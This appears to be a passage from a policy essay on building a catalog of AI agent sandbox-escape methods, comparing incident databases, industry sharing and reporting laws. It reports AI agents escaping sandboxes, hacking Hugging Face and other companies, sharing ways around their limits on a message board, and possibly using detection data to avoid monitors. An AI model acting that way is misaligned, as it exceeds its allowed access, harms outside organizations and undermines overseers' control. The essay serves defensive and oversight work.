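Without a catalog, individuals kept their own records. On August 5 Willison created the tag "accidental-cyberattacks" because, he explained, there were now too many incidents to keep track of otherwise. By October 10 the tag had 20 posts. They link to the original reports, often on the day of publication, and include cases that became public through the press, such as Meta's and Google's.

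The tag's one-sentence definition covers labs that accidentally attacked another organization while testing a model's hacking ability. Willison applies the tag loosely. The wiki messages came from a research exercise, and other posts under the tag include a podcast appearance and a joke addressed to agents in a file on Hugging Face's website. Eight of the 20 posts are mainly about the Hugging Face case.

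The weblog's tag has no entry for each method, no standard fields and no detection rules. A weblog doesn't need them, but without them a defender can't use the tag like LOLBAS. Anyone who wanted to know which incidents began with an open connection would have to read every post. The tag also depends on one person's time. The AI Incident Database is more structured. Its entry for the Hugging Face case has a number, a date, a list of the systems involved and links to 12 reports, but it still describes an event rather than a method.

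Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026), a post on a small blog, first counted six incidents, four involving Irregular. On August 6 it revised the count to seven incidents at four organizations, five involving Irregular. Irregular's own account would reduce those five to one underlying issue. A catalog organized by method could have a single entry for the open connection and attach each case to it, including any found later.

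### Open inquiries and changed sandboxes

In the autumn the organizations were still looking for further episodes, but their reports together do not give a total count. Irregular had not finished its audit when it published its account, and it promised a white paper on safe evaluation practices, including standards for internet access. AISI was auditing its past evaluations. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four known incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to other transcripts as well.

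The independent groups METR and Redwood Research had already published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the first notes in May, which are more useful for an entry about early signs.

Anthropic resumed its hacking evaluations with a classifier that blocks actions that appear to be escape attempts before they run. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach outside the sandbox. Near misses like these would be useful catalog entries because operators could learn from them before anyone was harmed.

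OpenAI made the larger changes to its infrastructure. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety before continuing advanced reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The guidelines cover the investigation of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. It runs them in sandboxes, separates workloads with virtual machines, and blocks internet access at the network level. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The software that runs the models enforces the stop, so research projects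 do not have to build their own. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the real internet, the system automatically pauses the run and alerts the security team.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools, because it concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the containment continually. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, groups these models' findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Once OpenAI has repaired the weaknesses, general descriptions of them could become catalog entries without any outside organization having been harmed.

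## The AI Incident Database and the Frontier Model Forum, public and private sharing

OpenAI's findings about its own containment can help other operators only if they are shared outside the company. Two channels already share information about AI failures in general. The AI Incident Database is public, and its editors build it mostly from press articles and company posts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, runs a private exchange among six large developers. Neither has entries for escape methods. Anyone who starts an escape catalog will have to choose between public and private sharing or combine them, and consider that some readers may be AI agents.

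### One entry for each event

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) traces the AI Incident Database to late 2018 and to the example of aviation, which became safe partly because the industry analyzed and archived its accidents. McGregor founded the database and leads the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it.

Each entry in the AI Incident Database covers one incident, an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors give each incident a number and a title, attach the reports they find, and name the companies and systems involved. They work from other people's accounts, so most titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly."

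The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the intrusion into Hugging Face. A short description mentions the flaw in the package server, and six editor's notes cover events from early July to late September. The editor inferred the incident's date, July 11, from Hugging Face's account. The entry names OpenAI as the system's developer and deployer, lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed, and marks the two companies' own posts as "responses" to separate them from press articles.

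The agents had first reached the internet in May, when they were already leaving notes for one another. These early signs would be the most useful to another operator, but the editor's notes start in July, so readers have to open the linked articles to learn about them.

The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Anthropic's evaluation incidents. Incident 1629, for example, has 16 reports and is dated July 30, the day Anthropic announced the case rather than the day it happened. Separate entries make sense in a database of events, since different companies suffered different harm, but a reader who wants to know about unintended internet connections has to find and combine the entries.

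The editors group some cases as "variants," which must have the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. A variant doesn't need to have been published elsewhere, so an operator could submit an unpublished case as one. A near miss would probably not qualify as a variant of a harmful incident, because the harms have to match.

### What the counts measure

The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* by its editor, Atherton (2026). Atherton placed 27 of them under scams and impersonation, and 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Those 11 include the Hugging Face case, but also a ransomware operator and a support chatbot that reportedly let strangers take over Instagram accounts.

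Atherton warns against reading such numbers as frequencies. The same batch includes many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports about manipulated election videos there and then searched for earlier ones. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff and went into the next batch.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. It has at least two entries for the same intrusion. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated July 21, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated July 25. Software wrote both summaries. An automatic monitor is faster and cheaper than an editor, but a tally of its entries would include this event twice. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal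 Database Gains Support* (2025) cites OECD figures showing that AI incidents rose almost 50% between April and October 2025. Some of that rise could come from heavier news coverage.

Neither collection can include unpublished incidents, except for variants that people submit directly to the AI Incident Database. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior in September. Most are probably minor, but even a small share could give an escape catalog more entries than all the public cases combined.

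### A private channel among six companies

The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives three categories of information that the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data;
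- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them, including information about the attackers and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy."

The list does not include containment failures. The Cowork case could fit the first category, since hidden instructions manipulated the model, and an agent's ability to break out could count as model autonomy. But a contractor's misconfigured network is not a model flaw, an attack on a model, or a model capability. A member that reads the agreement broadly might share it anyway, though a cautious lawyer could advise against it.

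The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The update gave no count of reports and no example of a fix that resulted from one, so outsiders can't judge how much the channel achieves. The Forum planned to invite other frontier AI companies to join on a trial basis.

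The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains the narrow scope. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous, mutual and dependent on trust, from incident reporting, which is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum considers voluntary sharing the better route for near misses and early warnings, and warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a duty to report.

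Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, including evaluating models, improving monitoring, and finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. If a report of an escape did enter the channel, recipients could therefore use it to check their sandboxes.

The Forum published this explanation on May 12, two weeks before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, so it may have widened the scope since. The Irregular cases would be a good test of whether it should. All four affected developers belong to the Forum, but Irregular, the one organization that worked with all of them, is not among the participants. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, and that they then informed the public one at a time. A channel limited to developers would have reached Irregular last, even though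 the contractor was in the best position to recognize a common cause.

### Records of harm and lawsuits

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share them. After eight years this has mostly not happened, and McGregor blames liability law. Someone suing for damages has to prove harm, and a company that records what its AI system did wrong, and why, creates a document that the plaintiff's lawyers can demand in court. This discourages companies from describing their failures, especially the companies that understand their failures best.

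McGregor's main example is a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction. About 2,000 other lawsuits were pending its outcome. Courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective, and McGregor expects this to make incident collection harder.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could open the way to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued instead that reporting lowers the risk, because a company that learned from shared incidents can prove that it acted reasonably. Neither offered evidence from actual cases. The effect probably depends on whether the company repaired the fault, since a record that it knew about the fault and failed to repair it would help the person suing.

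The 2026 disclosures are some evidence that liability doesn't always stop companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published breaches that some of the victims had not noticed, though only after OpenAI's case had made it riskier to stay quiet.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and advises governments to start with security incidents. Governments have cataloged security flaws for decades through systems such as CVE, and most companies accept that this serves them as well as the public. A government collection of product harms would meet far more resistance. McGregor also wants security incident data clearly labeled as such, because security and general safety specialists have different priorities and methods.

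Agent escapes only partly fit this plan. Unauthorized access to a computer is a familiar security matter, and the company reporting it is usually the victim, but a company that reports an escape may be admitting that its own agent was the intruder.

A technique catalog could ease the problem, because an entry needs a method and a check but can leave out the victim, date and company. McGregor notes that companies already keep "incident analogues" such as bug reports, which record faults without describing them as harm. Catalog entries could be based on these records. This would give companies only limited protection, because the internal records would still exist and readers might guess the source from the small number of large developers. For example, in July 2026 readers would soon have identified the company behind an anonymous entry about agents leaving notes on a package server.

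### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). California's law SB 53 requires frontier model developers to report "critical safety incidents."

Most of the definitions in both laws require harm to have already occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) found that this is true of all four kinds of serious incident in the EU law, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or bodily injury. The law also sets very high thresholds for catastrophes, such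 as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The paper found one trigger in SB 53 that requires no confirmed harm: a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls.

California officials said that the Hugging Face case did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organization GovAI. In late August no European authority had publicly confirmed receiving a report of any of the summer's breaches, but GovAI later wrote that OpenAI had notified the EU about the Hugging Face case. The EU rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards. GovAI points out that the public learned of these incidents from companies, victims, government evaluators and independent researchers, not through the reporting laws.

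Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention. Three would matter for escapes. A developer's loss of control over a system would trigger an immediate response without proof of harm, authorities would assess incidents with a common root cause together, and near misses would count if they revealed a fault that other systems might share. The second criterion comes from an EU rule for banks and other financial firms. Under that criterion, the Irregular cases would have formed one group instead of several small incidents that each fell below a threshold. The researchers tried their criteria on paper, using ten past incidents, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the criteria would cause in practice.

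### H.R. 9333 and reports without harm

A bill in the US Congress comes closer to what an escape catalog needs. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws, including a national database. NIST could also extend an existing database.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a condition or behavior that allows someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on an AI system's safety or security. The definition applies with or without "malicious intent or related harm." It would cover an agent that gets past its containment during a routine task, which MITRE's adversary-based format does not. It would also cover the invented library, where the technician's policy was only implied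 and nobody was harmed.

Reporting under the bill would be voluntary, so a company worried about lawsuits could choose not to report. For incidents, as opposed to flaws, NIST would only bring people together to consider whether tracking is worthwhile. The agency would have three years to report to Congress on the whole program.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously and sent it to the full House. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A separate bill, listed in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), went to another House committee in June with a single sponsor.

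Interest extends beyond the United States. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the pilot on October 28 at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. Wong argued that countries and companies should learn from one another's serious incidents.

### Google's reason for not disclosing

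Google learned in July that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. It told the public on September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported the case. *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (McKay, 2026) reports that Google told The New York Times it had concluded that Gemini stopped itself appropriately, that the case therefore did not demonstrate "model misalignment," and that a public announcement was unnecessary.

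Google made sure the three companies knew about the matter, worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, and reportedly notified federal authorities. This resembles coordinated disclosure. Jack Cable, head of the AI security company Corridor, objected that Google was trying to "hide behind the norms" of vulnerability disclosure, which was made for a different problem. Coordinated disclosure also normally ends with publication, and Google had not announced a date for it.

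Google's criterion concerns the model's behavior, but other operators needed to know about the setup. Whether or not Gemini was misaligned, it had an internet connection it should not have had and a target with a real company's name. A catalog limited to cases of misalignment would exclude the configuration mistakes that caused most of the year's incidents. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI is planning a disclosure framework for misalignment, which could have the same gap unless it also covers faulty containment.

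Google's silence probably did little direct damage. Irregular had already repaired the fault, and Anthropic and OpenAI had described similar cases by early August. Google mainly withheld confirmation that a fourth developer had the same problem, and any details of how the misunderstanding arose. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations about internet access. Other companies that hire outside testers could have used that warning in July.

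The channels would have handled the case differently:

| Channel | What leads to a record | Google's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A published report | Possible only from September 18 |
| Frontier Model Forum | A member's decision to share, within three categories | Possible from July, but outsiders would not know |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, usually with confirmed harm | Unclear, since Google says the model did no damage |
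| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Probably not, since the Hugging Face case did not qualify |
| H.R. 9333, if it passes | A voluntary report of a flaw | Eligible from July, if Google chose to report |

In every row, either somebody else had to find out first, the harm had to be large enough, or Google had to volunteer.

### When the reader is an agent

The older disputes over publication, such as the one about LOLDrivers, concern human attackers, but AI models could also use an escape catalog. A model could learn the entries during training, or an agent with web access could look them up from inside a sandbox. OpenAI's agents have already exchanged ways around their limits on a shared message board, and a public catalog could serve the same purpose.

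Developers can find and remove a text from their training data if its publisher puts a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in every copy. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, includes one meant to keep the answers out of training. But OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data.

A marker also fails when somebody copies the information without it. This is a particular problem for a technique catalog, because defenders are supposed to copy its entries. LOLBAS entries end up in detection rules, commercial products and blog posts, and few of those would preserve a marker. To find those copies, developers would have to look for the subject matter itself.

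Filtering training data by subject can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering did not noticeably hurt the models' unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use the information when it was included in their context, for instance in search results.

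Filtering would probably be harder for escapes than for dangerous biology, which is a fairly specialized subject. The knowledge needed to leave a container overlaps with what any good system administrator knows, so a developer who filtered it all out might end up with a model that could no longer set up containers. Operators would also have to block access to the catalog from inside the sandbox, because a filtered model can still use what it reads after training. For the same reason, defenders could give the catalog to an assistant that had never seen it in training and ask for help writing rules.

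### Private tests, logins and missing details

AISI keeps some test material from models by leaving tasks unpublished. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, a trial in which the evaluator could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This protects a test from the developer as well as from the model, but it doesn't replace a catalog because operators can't check their sandboxes against tests they can't see.

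A catalog could instead require a login. That would keep out web crawlers that collect training data, at least until a member leaked a copy. It would be less effective against an agent trying to get in, since several agents in 2026 used credentials that people had left exposed.

The maintainers could also publish entries without the details needed to carry out an escape. An entry might name the class of weakness, the setup that makes it possible and a way to check for it. Such an entry would still help an agent somewhat, as the hints in SandboxEscapeBench did.

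The detection field needs separate thought because an agent trying to avoid its monitors could use it too. LOLBAS publishes the traces that each misuse leaves because defenders need them, but the same list could help such an agent. A check for folders shared too widely is safer to publish, since the agent gains nothing from knowing about it once the operator has corrected the setting.

| Measure | Against learning in training | Against reading during a task | Cost to defenders |
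|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Works if developers filter for it and copies keep it | None | Very low |
| Private test set | Works while it stays private | Works while it stays private | Outsiders cannot inspect or reuse the tests |
| Login | Works until a copy leaks | Works unless the agent obtains a login | Some operators may not get access |
| No working details | Leaves less to learn | Leaves less to use | Testers have to build their own examples |

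### What models already know

The main counterargument is that known weaknesses are already too public for secrecy to help much. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited the misconfigurations in SandboxEscapeBench without hints, and Gemini guessed passwords without a catalog. Manuals, security blogs and vulnerability lists have described these methods for years, and a developer can't remove all that material without making an agent much less useful. Hiding one more description would have little effect on models but would leave operators' settings uncorrected.

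This argument is convincing for old, well-documented weaknesses, but it doesn't apply to new ones. When OpenAI's strongest models attack the company's own containment, they may find methods that no public text describes. Publishing such a method before the weakness is fixed would reveal it to other models. Even a list of public methods may help an agent escape, because it gathers the relevant ones in one place and leaves out thousands of others that would waste the agent's time. No experiment has yet tested this with a whole catalog.

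The age of a weakness is therefore a better guide than its severity to when maintainers should publish it. They could publish a severe but familiar weakness immediately and hold back a minor new one until operators had a fix.

### Fully public, tiered or members only

The Frontier Model Forum has a precedent for dividing information by audience. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme that sorts the results of biological safety tests into those the public should see, those only trusted experts should see and those that should stay private. The Forum is also preparing tools that it considers too sensitive to publish, and wants to share them with more organizations.

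For escapes, the public tier could hold the class of weakness, the setup and the check. Vetted evaluators and defenders could also see the traces and unpatched flaws. Working escape methods could stay with the organization that found them and the vendor that has to fix the flaws they exploit.

| Option | Who gains | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Every operator, including the smallest; researchers; also attackers and agents | Companies that will not contribute under these terms |
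| Tiered | Everyone gets the checks; vetted teams also get traces and unpatched flaws | Operators and open-source developers without the contacts to pass vetting |
| Members only | The members, who can speak more freely | Contractors, victims, smaller developers and most people who run agents |

A members-only catalog would probably receive the most candid reports, but it would miss much of the problem. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that attention to the largest developers has obscured the risk from everyone else's agents. By early 2026 people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, half of them meant for unconstrained environments. In June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The people who run such models do not belong to the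 Forum, and many have no security staff. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting independent of the developers.

Broader industry groups could fill part of the gap. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange. How useful the exchange is for sharing information about escapes will depend on whether it accepts reports of faulty setups as well as threats, and whether a contractor like Irregular can join.

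Somebody would have to decide who can see a tiered catalog's restricted entries and when to make those entries public. If the large developers made both decisions, they could keep embarrassing entries restricted after the security reason had passed. A fixed deadline, as in coordinated disclosure, would limit this. The public tier would also have to be useful by itself, because some people who need it will never apply for vetted access. A technician at a town library, for example, could read a one-page public entry about shared folders and correct the setting that day.
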